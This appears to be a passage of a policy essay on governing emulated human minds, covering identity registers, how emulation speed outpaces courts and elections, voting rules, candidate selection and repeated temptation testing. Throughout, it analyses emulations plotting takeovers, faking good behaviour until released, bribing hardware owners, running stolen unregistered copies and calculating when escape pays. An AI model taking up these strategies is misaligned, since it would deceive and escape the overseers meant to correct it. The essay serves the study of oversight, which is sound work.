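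Each fork would then need its own identity, linked to its parent's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) bases an agent's identity mainly on a private cryptographic key, because nobody without the key can forge the agent's signature. If an emulation stored the key in its memory, this would fail at the first fork, because both copies would know the key. The key would have to be kept in tamper-resistant hardware outside the mind, and the register would have to issue a new one whenever a copy started. The linked identities would form a family tree showing when each copy split off. Customers could use it to judge how much one copy's fraud should count against another, and election officials could use it to give all the copies a single shared vote.

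A register also has to detect when the mind behind a name changes. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed persistent identifiers for AI systems. Hu and colleagues compare these to aircraft tail numbers, but object that an agent can change silently, whereas modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate. They propose tying the name cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation. That method would not work directly for an emulation, because its synapses change with every experience. The register would have to distinguish ordinary learning from editing, perhaps by having the hardware log every outside change and every restart from a backup. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that how fine-grained such checks should be is an unsolved problem even for AI agents.

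*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of schemes such as World ID hold only if nobody can resell or share a credential. A lineage could get around this by paying poor people for the use of their credentials. The paper also notes that limiting who gets in doesn't stop members from concentrating influence afterwards. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that an authority has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, and that making sure each party has only one identity takes a manual or in-person process, which is slow and expensive. If thousands of copies started and ended every hour, an authority could check only the lineages this way, and machines would have to register the forks.

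A register can work without making everyone's life public. Friedman and Resnick propose names that a person can obtain only once for each area of life, and they explain the cryptography by analogy with envelopes. Someone writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The registrar checks that this person has not already asked for a name in that area, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The person can now prove that the name is registered and that they have no other in that area, but the registrar doesn't know what the name is. This stops a cheat from starting again under a new name in the same area, and it lets a patient join a support group without an employer finding out.

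For emulations, this protection conflicts with the family tree. If outsiders can see which lineage a copy belongs to, they can hold its siblings' conduct against it, and the copy has less privacy than a human with the same kind of certificate. A copy that ran away from an abusive owner would be as easy to recognise as one that ran away from its debts. The central authority that Douceur's result requires would have to decide which of them deserved a new name. By removing a copy from the register, it could also leave that copy with no one willing to hire or run it.

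## Can human-speed courts and elections restrain faster minds?

Courts need time to hear cases, parliaments need time to pass laws, and whoever ran a register of emulations would need time to investigate a suspicious copy. These institutions work at the pace of the people in them. How easily emulations could act before the institutions respond depends on how fast emulations can think, and estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about 200.

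### How fast could an emulation run?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. Neurons are slow compared with electronic circuits and work in parallel, so spreading an emulation's brain over twice as much hardware could make it think twice as fast. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he explained that he based the figure of 1,000 on how fast an economy of emulations might grow, perhaps doubling every month or so. At that speed, an emulation would experience a month as about 83 years, roughly when he thinks it would have to retire.

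A calculation based on today's chips gives a limit of about five times human speed. Simulators usually advance a brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so an emulation running at *N* times human speed has to finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds. If its brain is spread over 20,000 H100 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. The chips then have to exchange signals before any of them can start the next step. If that takes *m* microseconds,

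maximum speed-up = 100 / (11 + *m*).

At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for the signals. At ten times, a step can take only 10 microseconds, less than the updating alone takes. At 1,000 times, it can take only 0.1 microseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so signals could not cross a large data centre.

No one has come close to running a model the size of a human brain at even five times human speed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion highly simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain on 14,012 graphics chips.

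Using more chips could raise the limit, because each chip would have fewer neurons to update. If exchanging signals takes 5 microseconds, doubling the number of chips raises the limit from about 6 to 9.5. But no number of chips could raise it above 20, because the signals would still take 5 microseconds. Extra chips can even slow a simulation down. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues simulated a square millimetre of cortex at 22.7 times real time, a record for that model. When they doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Their model has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain.

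The chips may not need to wait for one another at every step. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so simulators can exchange them less often without making errors, as long as the time between exchanges is no longer than the shortest delay. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, went further and let each part of a simulation run ahead for several steps. If a signal arrives late, the program goes back and recalculates only the neurons that the signal affects. This made a simulation of a marmoset's brain up to 1.4 times faster.

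Simpler neuron models could make a bigger difference. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second, depending on the level of detail. If the simplest models were good enough for a human mind, the 11 microseconds might shrink to about one. Specialised chips can also reduce computation when few neurons are firing. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that a fruit-fly model on such chips ran faster than real time when its activity was sparse.

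Together, these changes might allow emulations to run at 20 or even 100 times human speed, though nobody has shown this for a whole brain. Reaching 1,000 times would probably require a machine only a few metres across or very different hardware. Hanson's figure describes a mature industry, and he expects the first emulations to run at close to human speed. A sensible plan would therefore assume about five times human speed at first and treat 1,000 times as a later possibility.

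### How long a trial lasts for a fast mind

For an emulation running at five times human speed, a one-year trial would last five subjective years and a four-year term of office would last 20. At 1,000 times human speed, they would last 1,000 and 4,000 subjective years.

Suppose that an emulation has a plan to seize power that takes ten subjective years of work. An institution can interrupt the plan only if it acts before those ten years are over. If the institution takes *T* years of clock time, it is quick enough when the speed-up is below

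10 / *T*.

The table applies this to real durations. The security firm Mandiant found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside a computer network for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. A 2020 report by the National Center for State Courts on 136 American courts found that the average felony case took 256 days. The United States passed the Dodd–Frank Act, the table's example of legislation, 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

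| Check | Clock time | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | Too slow above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an intruder | 11 days | 55 days | 30 years | 330 times |
| Trying a felony | 256 days | 3.5 years | 700 years | 14 times |
| Passing a major law | 22 months | 9 years | 1,800 years | 5.5 times |
| Waiting for the next election | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years | 2.5 times |

Elections would fail first, at speeds that today's hardware might allow. New laws would fail next, then trials, then detection. These figures assume that a plot takes ten subjective years. If it took one, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, and elections would be too slow to stop even plotters running at human speed. This is already true of ordinary coups, which is why countries don't rely on elections to stop them.

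Many plans also involve waiting for the physical world. If a plan takes *A* years of thinking and *B* years of waiting for deliveries, construction or human allies, it takes

*A* / speed-up + *B*

years of clock time. With ten years of thinking and one of waiting, a plotter at 1,000 times human speed still needs a year and about four days, which gives detectives and perhaps a court time to act. Fast emulations would be most dangerous where *B* is close to zero, as in breaking into computers, moving money or manipulating other emulations.

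A slow trial matters less if the court can stop the suspect first. Human courts already issue emergency orders within hours and hold some defendants in custody until trial. A court could pause an emulation for as long as the judges needed. But if an innocent emulation were paused for 256 days while its friends ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would wake to find them 700 years older. Courts would need good evidence before pausing anyone, and that evidence would also take time to collect.

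The delay also weakens deterrence if the suspect keeps running in the meantime. If the suspect discounts the future by 1% per subjective year, a penalty after 256 days keeps about 97% of its deterrent effect at five times human speed, about half at 100 times and less than a thousandth at 1,000 times.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The closest precedent is automated trading, in which computer programs buy and sell faster than people can supervise. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4% for the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then mostly recovered.

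A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program adjusted its selling to how much other people were trading but not to the price, so it sold faster as panic increased trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those thirteen minutes as nine days.

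An automatic rule stopped the fall in the E-Mini. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that a cascade of orders was about to push the price down too far, and paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could submit new orders but nothing could execute. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to come in. The price then began to rise, although the original program kept selling until 2:51. The pause did not stop a second crisis that was starting in individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. FIA, a trade association, notes that there were still far fewer orders waiting in the market than before the crash.

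The separate rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered, because prices had not fallen far enough. Regulators could not act in time either. Their first account, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared twelve days later. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that investigators had to analyse data on more than 19 billion traded shares, with price quotes for every millisecond of the day, which helps explain the delay. The final report followed at the end of September. In 2015 police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Prosecutors said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and a court sentenced him in 2020. Economists still dispute how much he contributed.

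Human institutions did better at repairing the damage. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. This remedy was possible because a trade is an entry in a record and both parties were still subject to the exchange's rules, so it would not work for a killing or the theft of a secret. Within weeks, regulators also began introducing automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

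Automatic rules also have weaknesses. An advisory committee praised the five-second pause but warned that it might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock market when prices fell by a set amount. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before the halt, and the government suspended the rule within a week. A plotting emulation could similarly finish its work just before reaching a known limit, or stay slightly below it.

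Most traders in 2010 wanted the market to recover, and the trading programs were not plotting anything. But an emulation that opposed its overseers would use a pause to plan. At 1,000 times human speed, a five-second pause would give it 83 minutes, so an effective circuit breaker would have to pause the emulation as well as whatever it was doing.

### One person, a million votes

Elections would come too rarely to restrain faster minds, and copying could decide who wins them. If every running emulation had a vote, one person could win an election in a country of a million people by making just over a million copies, which would need to run only on polling day. High running costs would prevent this at first, but not indefinitely.

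Dearnaley's rule that all copies of one person share a single vote would prevent this. In *3. Uploading*, the copies share the vote of the original biological person, who must also share it if they survive the scan. Dearnaley thinks this fits the human sense of fairness, because it counts each individual as of when they were undoubtedly a single individual. He would divide human rights and moral worth in the same way.

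He leaves open how the copies should divide the vote, and a careless answer would bring back the original problem. If all running copies had equal shares, an owner could fork the most obedient copy until its descendants outnumbered the rest of the lineage. A better rule would have each copy give half its share to the new copy when it forks. A copy with half the vote could then make a thousand more, but together they would still have only half.

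One of Dearnaley's readers doubted that people's sense of fairness supports the rule. Societies have often denied most people power, and even today no country lets every human vote. This objection applies more to Dearnaley's reason for the rule than to the rule itself, which could still be a sensible compromise if both humans and emulations would accept it.

The more serious difficulty is that copies grow apart. Two copies that separated fifty subjective years ago would still have only half a vote each, whereas identical twins each have a full vote even though they began as one embryo. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive lineages to earn most of the wages in an economy of emulations. A workforce of billions might then share about 1,000 votes. By Dearnaley's own argument about sabotage, it would be dangerous to leave so many skilled workers with almost no say.

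*The Age of Em* also rejects one vote per emulation. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed could work, although it would require intrusive monitoring. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 copies running at human speed. In his model, both cost about the same to run, so nobody could gain votes by splitting into slower copies. But the rule would give power to whoever could afford the most hardware, and biological humans cannot speed up.

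Suppose that a country has a million humans and 100 lineages, each with 100,000 copies running at ten times human speed.

| Voting rule | Emulations' share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | 91% |
| One vote per original person | 0.01% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 99% |

None of these results looks stable. A constitution could instead give humans and emulations separate chambers, each able to block laws that affected both. This would protect humans from being outvoted, but it would also deepen the division between the two groups that worries Katja Grace.

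The two groups would also disagree about how often to vote. For emulations at 1,000 times human speed, a term of four subjective years would pass in 35 hours of clock time, and humans could not follow a new campaign every day and a half. If elections kept to the human calendar, an emulated president would have 4,000 subjective years to take control of the courts and the press before facing the voters. One remedy would be to require anyone who governs humans to run at human speed while in office. Hanson, however, thinks managers and rulers would run faster than those below them, and that this would make strong central rule easier.

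### Police and judges as fast as the suspects

A court staffed by emulations at 1,000 times human speed could do 256 days' work in about six hours. It could also have better evidence than human courts. Hanson expects emulations to save archive copies of themselves often, perhaps every five subjective minutes. Investigators could restart a copy saved just before a crime and ask what it knew and intended. This would raise questions about privacy and self-incrimination, but it might settle cases that now depend on guesses about someone's state of mind.

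Cases involving humans would go more slowly. An hour of testimony from a human witness would last six weeks for the judge, who would have to slow down or do other work between answers. A fast court would be most useful in disputes among emulations and for emergency orders.

The harder problem is who would check the fast police and judges. They would have the same speed that made fast criminals dangerous, and legal authority as well. If they were all copies of one person, they might all be corrupt or mistaken in the same way. Recruiting them from several lineages would help, and judges could be barred from trying copies of themselves. Hanson warns that favouritism within a lineage would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today.

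Hanson also describes a way to inspect an organisation without exposing its secrets. A copy of a police chief and a copy of a sceptical citizen enter a sealed computer, which he calls a safe. The chief's copy shows the citizen's copy everything. The computer then sends out only a yes or no, such as whether the citizen's copy is satisfied. Many different citizens could repeat the inspection. But the answer comes without reasons, and biological humans would have to rely on emulations they trusted. The police must also not control the computer, or they could fake the answer.

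Dearnaley's alternative, a legal system run by an aligned AI, is available only if somebody aligns AI first.

Humans could keep some control by making the powers of the fast police temporary. If a force lost its computers and legal authority every month unless a human committee renewed them, the committee could stop the force by doing nothing, without having to notice an abuse, agree on a response and enforce it. A month would still last 83 years for the fastest officers, long enough to deceive or bribe a small committee, so someone outside their reach would have to control the power supply.

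### Delays and speed limits

Humans could also require a delay before certain decisions take effect. The American stock exchange IEX, for example, has held incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second since 2016 so that the fastest traders can't exploit slightly outdated prices. For emulations, a new law, a large transfer of money or a change to a weapons system might take effect only after 30 days. The delay would not prevent crimes, because criminals would ignore it.

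Delays help only if humans can understand the proposals in time. If checking a day's work takes a fraction *r* of the time it took to produce, the number of full-time human reviewers that one emulation needs is

speed-up × *r*.

If a person can check work in a tenth of the time a person would take to do it, an emulation running at five times human speed needs half of one reviewer's time, and one running at 1,000 times human speed needs 100 reviewers. A million emulations at the higher speed would need 100 million reviewers. Humans would have to limit their checks to a few important decisions and rely on fixed rules for the rest.

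Limiting how fast emulations run would protect all the slower institutions at once. In the earlier example, elections remain useful below about 2.5 times human speed and trials below 14. Today's hardware may limit emulations to about five times human speed anyway, so a legal limit would sacrifice little at first, and countries might find it easier to agree on one before anybody profited from breaking it. As hardware improved, companies and countries would be more tempted to cheat so they could think faster than their rivals. Dearnaley suggests that emulations might get abilities such as extra speed in exchange for giving up mental privacy, accepting close supervision or agreeing to changes that make them more aligned.

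A speed limit would not reduce the total work that emulations could do, because 1,000 copies at human speed can do as much as one running 1,000 times as fast. But the copies would have to talk to one another and divide up the problem, and some tasks can't be divided. A plot among them would unfold at a pace humans could follow, although there would be many more plotters to watch. A speed limit would therefore work best alongside a limit on copying.

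Either limit would depend on who controls the computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from theft, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if it is easy to steal. An emulation could use stolen processors to run unregistered copies at any speed the hardware allowed, and those copies could help to steal more processors. If the number of copies doubled every subjective month, one copy at 1,000 times human speed would become 1,000 in about seven hours. Early emulations would need too many chips for anyone to do this unnoticed.

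Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Since they wrote, chips have become much faster and more plentiful. The world's AI chips may now be equivalent to about 40 million H100s, enough to run around 2,000 emulations if each needs 20,000 H100s. If hardware became 1,000 times more capable before anyone learned to scan a brain, the first successful scan could be run as two million copies almost at once, before courts had tried any case involving an emulation.

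"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2013) tentatively recommends developing brain emulation openly, with published methods and free software, but only if the computers that run emulations can be made secure. If they can't, publishing the software would help thieves run stolen minds outside any court's control.

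## Could careful choice and testing of people replace the lost constraints?

If courts and elections are too slow to restrain fast minds, people could try to rely on them less by emulating only trustworthy people and testing the emulations before giving them any power. Even a random group includes some people who stay honest when nobody can catch them, so a careful search should do better than chance. But it is hard to find such people and to check that they would behave as well once emulated.

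### Whom to scan first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Yana Feygin, Kelly Morris and Roman Yampolskiy base their selection plan partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are friendly, charitable, content with their lives and hopeful about humanity. Candidates should also care about everyone's welfare and have little interest in power. They would exclude people with brain injuries, convictions for violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder.

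Feygin and colleagues propose selecting people in three stages. Applicants first give their medical details and write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. Those who remain take tests of personality, values and intelligence. The tests would be rather long and tedious, to put off people with little interest. Finally, a small group lives with the researchers for as long as the project can afford, so that the researchers can see how the candidates treat one another and the candidates have time to change their minds.

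Parts of this plan could select the wrong people. Tedious tests favour the applicants who most want to be uploaded, and these may not be the safest, since the reward includes a form of immortality. Candidates who live with the researchers also know that they are being judged, which gives them a strong reason to behave better than usual.

Feygin and colleagues would also prefer to emulate someone passive and averse to conflict. But an emulation of such a person might find it hard to refuse an owner who told it to do harm. Fear of confrontation is one explanation of why Milgram's participants kept pressing the shock switches.

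### What tests and background checks predict

Employers have for decades used integrity tests, which are questionnaires meant to identify applicants who are likely to steal, skip work or break rules. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and found that the tests predicted misconduct at work with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 in employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Records miss a lot of misconduct, which may explain part of the gap. But people who give a flattering picture of themselves on a test will probably do the same in a survey, which would raise the self-report correlation.

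Researchers disagree about how well integrity tests predict job performance. An earlier review, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, put the correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41, while Van Iddekinge and colleagues put the correlation with job performance at 0.15. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the lower estimates used only part of the evidence and drew on scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues stood by their results. They had also found higher correlations with job performance in studies by test publishers (0.27) than in studies by others (0.12). In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the correlation at 0.31, but with so much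 variation that it would be below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

Even a modest correlation is useful when there are many applicants. Suppose one applicant in ten would seriously abuse a position of trust, and the project picks someone from the top-scoring tenth. If honesty and test scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.32 lowers the risk from 10% to about 3%, and a correlation of 0.15 lowers it to about 6%. That would be a good result for a shop hiring cashiers, but it is much less reassuring for a project that plans to make a million copies of the person it picks.

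Criminal records are a less reliable guide to misconduct at work than one might expect. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) followed 930 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s. Convictions before the age of 18 had no relation to misconduct at work at 26, but a diagnosis of conduct disorder, a lasting pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in youth, did predict it. However, *Can Childhood Factors Predict Workplace Deviance* looked at the same group at 32 and found that none of the childhood factors it examined predicted misconduct among the women.

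How well a person's background predicts their conduct also depends on the job. *Criminal background and job performance*, by Minor, Persico and Weiss, studied mostly call-centre workers in the United States. Sales staff with a criminal record were more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs for misconduct, but the link was weaker and less certain among customer service staff. Employers had chosen to hire these people despite their records, so the study can't show how other applicants would have behaved. Still, if the same background can predict different conduct in sales and in customer service, it is probably a poor guide to how someone would behave as a software mind.

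### Who would volunteer?

The first scans will probably destroy the brain and may well fail, so people who volunteer while healthy are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk. Suppose one person in ten is a reckless gambler, and 2% of gamblers would volunteer but only 0.1% of everyone else would. Gamblers would then make up 69% of the volunteers. Their recklessness is worrying because an emulation may later have to decide whether to try a dangerous experiment or seize an opportunity for power.

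One suggestion is to scan the preserved brains of people who have already died, such as those who paid a cryonics company to store them in the hope of revival. They lost nothing by agreeing to a destructive scan, so their agreement is little evidence of their attitude to risk. But they aren't a random sample either, because few people go to such lengths to escape death. Nobody can interview them or watch how they live with others, and they may not have agreed to become the first of many copies. Researchers would also lack recordings of their living brains, which help to check an emulation.

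Volunteers who are dying of an illness that spares the brain might be better candidates. They too have little to lose from the scan, but researchers could get to know them and record their brain activity first. They might still be desperate enough to hide their faults.

### Putting one mind through the same temptation

Whoever the project chooses, testing the emulation could reveal far more than any questionnaire. Testers can restart an emulation from a saved state so that, unlike a person, it faces the same temptation again with no memory of the earlier test. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests testing an emulation repeatedly this way and then giving it a carefully defined role. Shulman adds that testers could stage situations and observe the emulation's software directly to learn what its loyalties are.

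Nobody has seen how a person would behave as a software mind, and testing emulations is the best answer so far to that problem. Testers could put an emulation in charge of its own copies, or let it believe that nobody could trace what it did. They could also change one detail at a time. If a copy took a bribe only when it thought the logs were off, they would learn that its honesty depended on believing it was watched.

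How much a clean record proves depends on its length. If an emulation has a chance *f* of failing each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

An emulation that fails 1% of tests would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. So if an emulation does pass 300 in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The table shows how many failures this limit allows in 10,000 real temptations, and how much the tests would cost if each lasted an hour and an emulation cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, which is the estimate for the first emulations.

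| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures that would allow in 10,000 temptations | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | $0.6–2.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $6–24 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $60–240 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $0.6–2.4 billion |

A hundred failures might be tolerable if each were a small theft, but even the result in the last row would not be good enough if one of the failures were a coup.

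These figures also assume that every test provides fresh evidence. If testers restart the same saved state in the same situation, and the software has no random element, it will do exactly the same thing all 300 times, so the 300 runs amount to one test. Changing the situation helps, but the results will still be related, because the same mind is responding and the same people are inventing the temptations. If the results correlate at only 0.1, the formula for correlated opinions implies that 300 tests provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

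The tests might also all omit the conditions that would make the emulation behave badly. If Yudkowsky is right that people can have a reaction to real power that nothing has yet triggered, a thousand tests with small bribes would not reveal it. Testing a new emulation also would not show how it will behave after a century of subjective time. Testers could run a copy ahead of the original to find out, but at five times human speed, even fifty subjective years would take ten calendar years and cost $1.8 billion to $7 billion.

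Testers also have to decide what counts as failing. If they treat every act of disobedience as a failure, they will reject emulations that refuse to harm people along with those that want to steal. The emulations that pass may be ones that would obey an order to harm someone, as many participants in Milgram's experiments did when they gave what they believed were 450-volt shocks.

### A mind that suspects a test

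An emulation of someone who had volunteered for scanning would expect tests and might guess when one was under way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) compares such an emulation to a prisoner, who can have good reasons to obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. The emulation could behave well until its release and then do what it had wanted all along.

More tests do not solve this. Suppose that 10% of candidates are untrustworthy, and that half of those would recognise every test and behave. Even if an endless series of tests caught all the others, the chance that an emulation with a perfect record was untrustworthy would be

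0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90),

or about 5%. Testing would have halved the risk but could never lower it further.

Testers do have some advantages. They can learn from every test, which a restarted emulation cannot. They might also learn to detect suspicion in an emulation's brain activity and ignore the results of any test it had recognized as a test. But the most important tests are probably the hardest to disguise, because a country that an emulation could take over is much harder to fake than an unlocked cash box.

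Bradley and Saad mention the idea of leaving an emulation unsure whether it has been released, so that it always behaves as if someone might be watching. This would restore some of the restraint that comes from being watched. But an emulation that thought the people around it might be part of a test could care less about hurting them.

Another danger is that testers will edit an emulation each time it fails and then test it again. They would eventually get one that passed, but the edits might only have made it better at passing tests, without making it behave better elsewhere. It would also no longer be the person they had chosen, so that person's good character would be weaker evidence of how it would behave.

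### Many people and many owners

A project that can't be sure of any one person could emulate many different people, so that no single bad choice would be disastrous. Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different cultures at once, partly to give them company. They would prefer a team of AI safety researchers, who could reduce the danger from a member who went wrong.

If one person in five would take everything they could when unobserved, as in the earlier example, scanning 20 people at random instead of one would cut the chance that all the copies were like that from 20% to practically zero. But it would raise the chance that at least one lineage was like that from 20% to 99%. Scanning a more diverse group is therefore worthwhile only if the other lineages can restrain the bad ones.

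It also assumes that the lineages stay roughly equal. Salamon warns that a single clan could take over by buying up hardware or hacking into it. If 20 lineages start out equal and one grows 10% a month faster than the rest, it will outnumber all the others combined in about two and a half years. Preventing this would require a limit on each lineage's share of the world's hardware and a register good enough to enforce it.

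The lineages must also fail independently. Twenty people who passed the same tests may share a fault the tests missed, and a team of AI safety researchers might all be persuaded by the same bad argument. Even very different emulations could unite against humans if they came to see themselves as one group.

Shulman expects that competition between lineages would push them to accept risky changes to their minds, until little that humans value was left. So he suggests choosing and shaping the first emulations carefully, in the hope that benevolent ones would come to coordinate the whole world and end the competition. But if the choice were wrong, no other lineage would be strong enough to correct it. Since neither questionnaires nor tests can rule out a bad choice, a balance among many lineages seems safer, at least at first.

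Another safeguard is to have other people control the hardware. An emulation that can't buy, rent or steal processors can't multiply without permission, and the hardware's owners can switch it off. But it might persuade or bribe them. Suppose that each of five organisations can stop the machines on its own, and that an emulation has a 10% chance of winning over any one of them. To be sure of staying on, it must win over all five, and if they decide independently, its chance of doing so is one in 100,000. But if each organisation also has a 10% chance of abusing its switch, for example by demanding money not to use it, the chance that at least one will do so is 41%.

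An off switch is useful only if people are willing to use it. If emulations ran the power grid and the hospitals, turning them off might kill more people than leaving them on. Having outsiders own the machines that run emulations also conflicts with Hanson's advice to let emulations hold property and trade like everyone else, so that they have reasons to keep the peace. A possible compromise is to let them own houses, shares and savings but not those machines. Their lives would still depend on whoever owns the machines, and they might not accept that for long.

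### What safety measures would do to emulations

Bradley and Saad argue that making emulated minds safe may involve treating them terribly. They imagine a company called OpenMind that creates an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind secretly tests how she chooses when her values conflict with human interests, and tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she still behaves well. By the time customers can hire her, the testing has lasted about ten million subjective years.

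The paper lists ten ways OpenMind may wrong Emma. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her. It also holds back her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad think developers have the burden of justifying what they do, even if there is only a 1% chance that an emulation has interests like those of a human. They do not predict that a typical emulation will be treated in all ten ways, or claim that ethical testing is impossible.

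Giving Emma a pleasant life overall would not excuse mistreating her. Bradley and Saad cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague and can't excuse it by having once supported her pay rise. A happy life for the final version would also do nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind destroyed. The company might argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise reach the same goal first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

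An emulation of one volunteer would be better off than Emma in one respect, because it would remember agreeing to the tests. People who join psychology experiments sometimes accept that the researchers may mislead them, and a volunteer could do the same before the scan. However, a copy might change its mind halfway through, and the earlier consent would mean little if the copy could not then stop. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation has to honour a contract that only the original person signed, and whether it would be ethical to terminate one that stopped working.

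Testers could also pause copies after the tests instead of deleting them. But 30,000 tests could leave 30,000 paused people, and running them all at once would take about 600 million H100 chips, 15 times the world's current supply. Most of the copies might stay paused for decades, or forever.

Mistreatment could also make emulations more dangerous. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma sometimes turns against her makers' aims when she suffers exclusion or betrayal, until they edit most of this tendency out of her. Humans often punish unfair treatment even at a cost to themselves, and an emulation would inherit that tendency. It would also have less to lose. Suppose that its present life is worth *w* to it, a successful escape is worth 100 and getting caught leaves it with nothing. If it cares only about the result, it should try to escape when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

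*p* × 100 > *w*.

An emulation whose life is worth 60 would need a better than 60% chance of success. If constant testing and the prospect of deletion lowered the value of its life to 10, a chance of just over 10% would be enough.

Mistreatment would not make every emulation rebel, since many people who suffer injustice never turn to violence. But it would give even a decent emulation a reason to rebel, and perhaps a justification. Owners could lower the risk by telling emulations in general terms how the tests work, letting them refuse the cruellest ones and promising them a good life afterwards. Each concession has a drawback; for example, an emulation that knows more about the tests can fake its way through them more easily.
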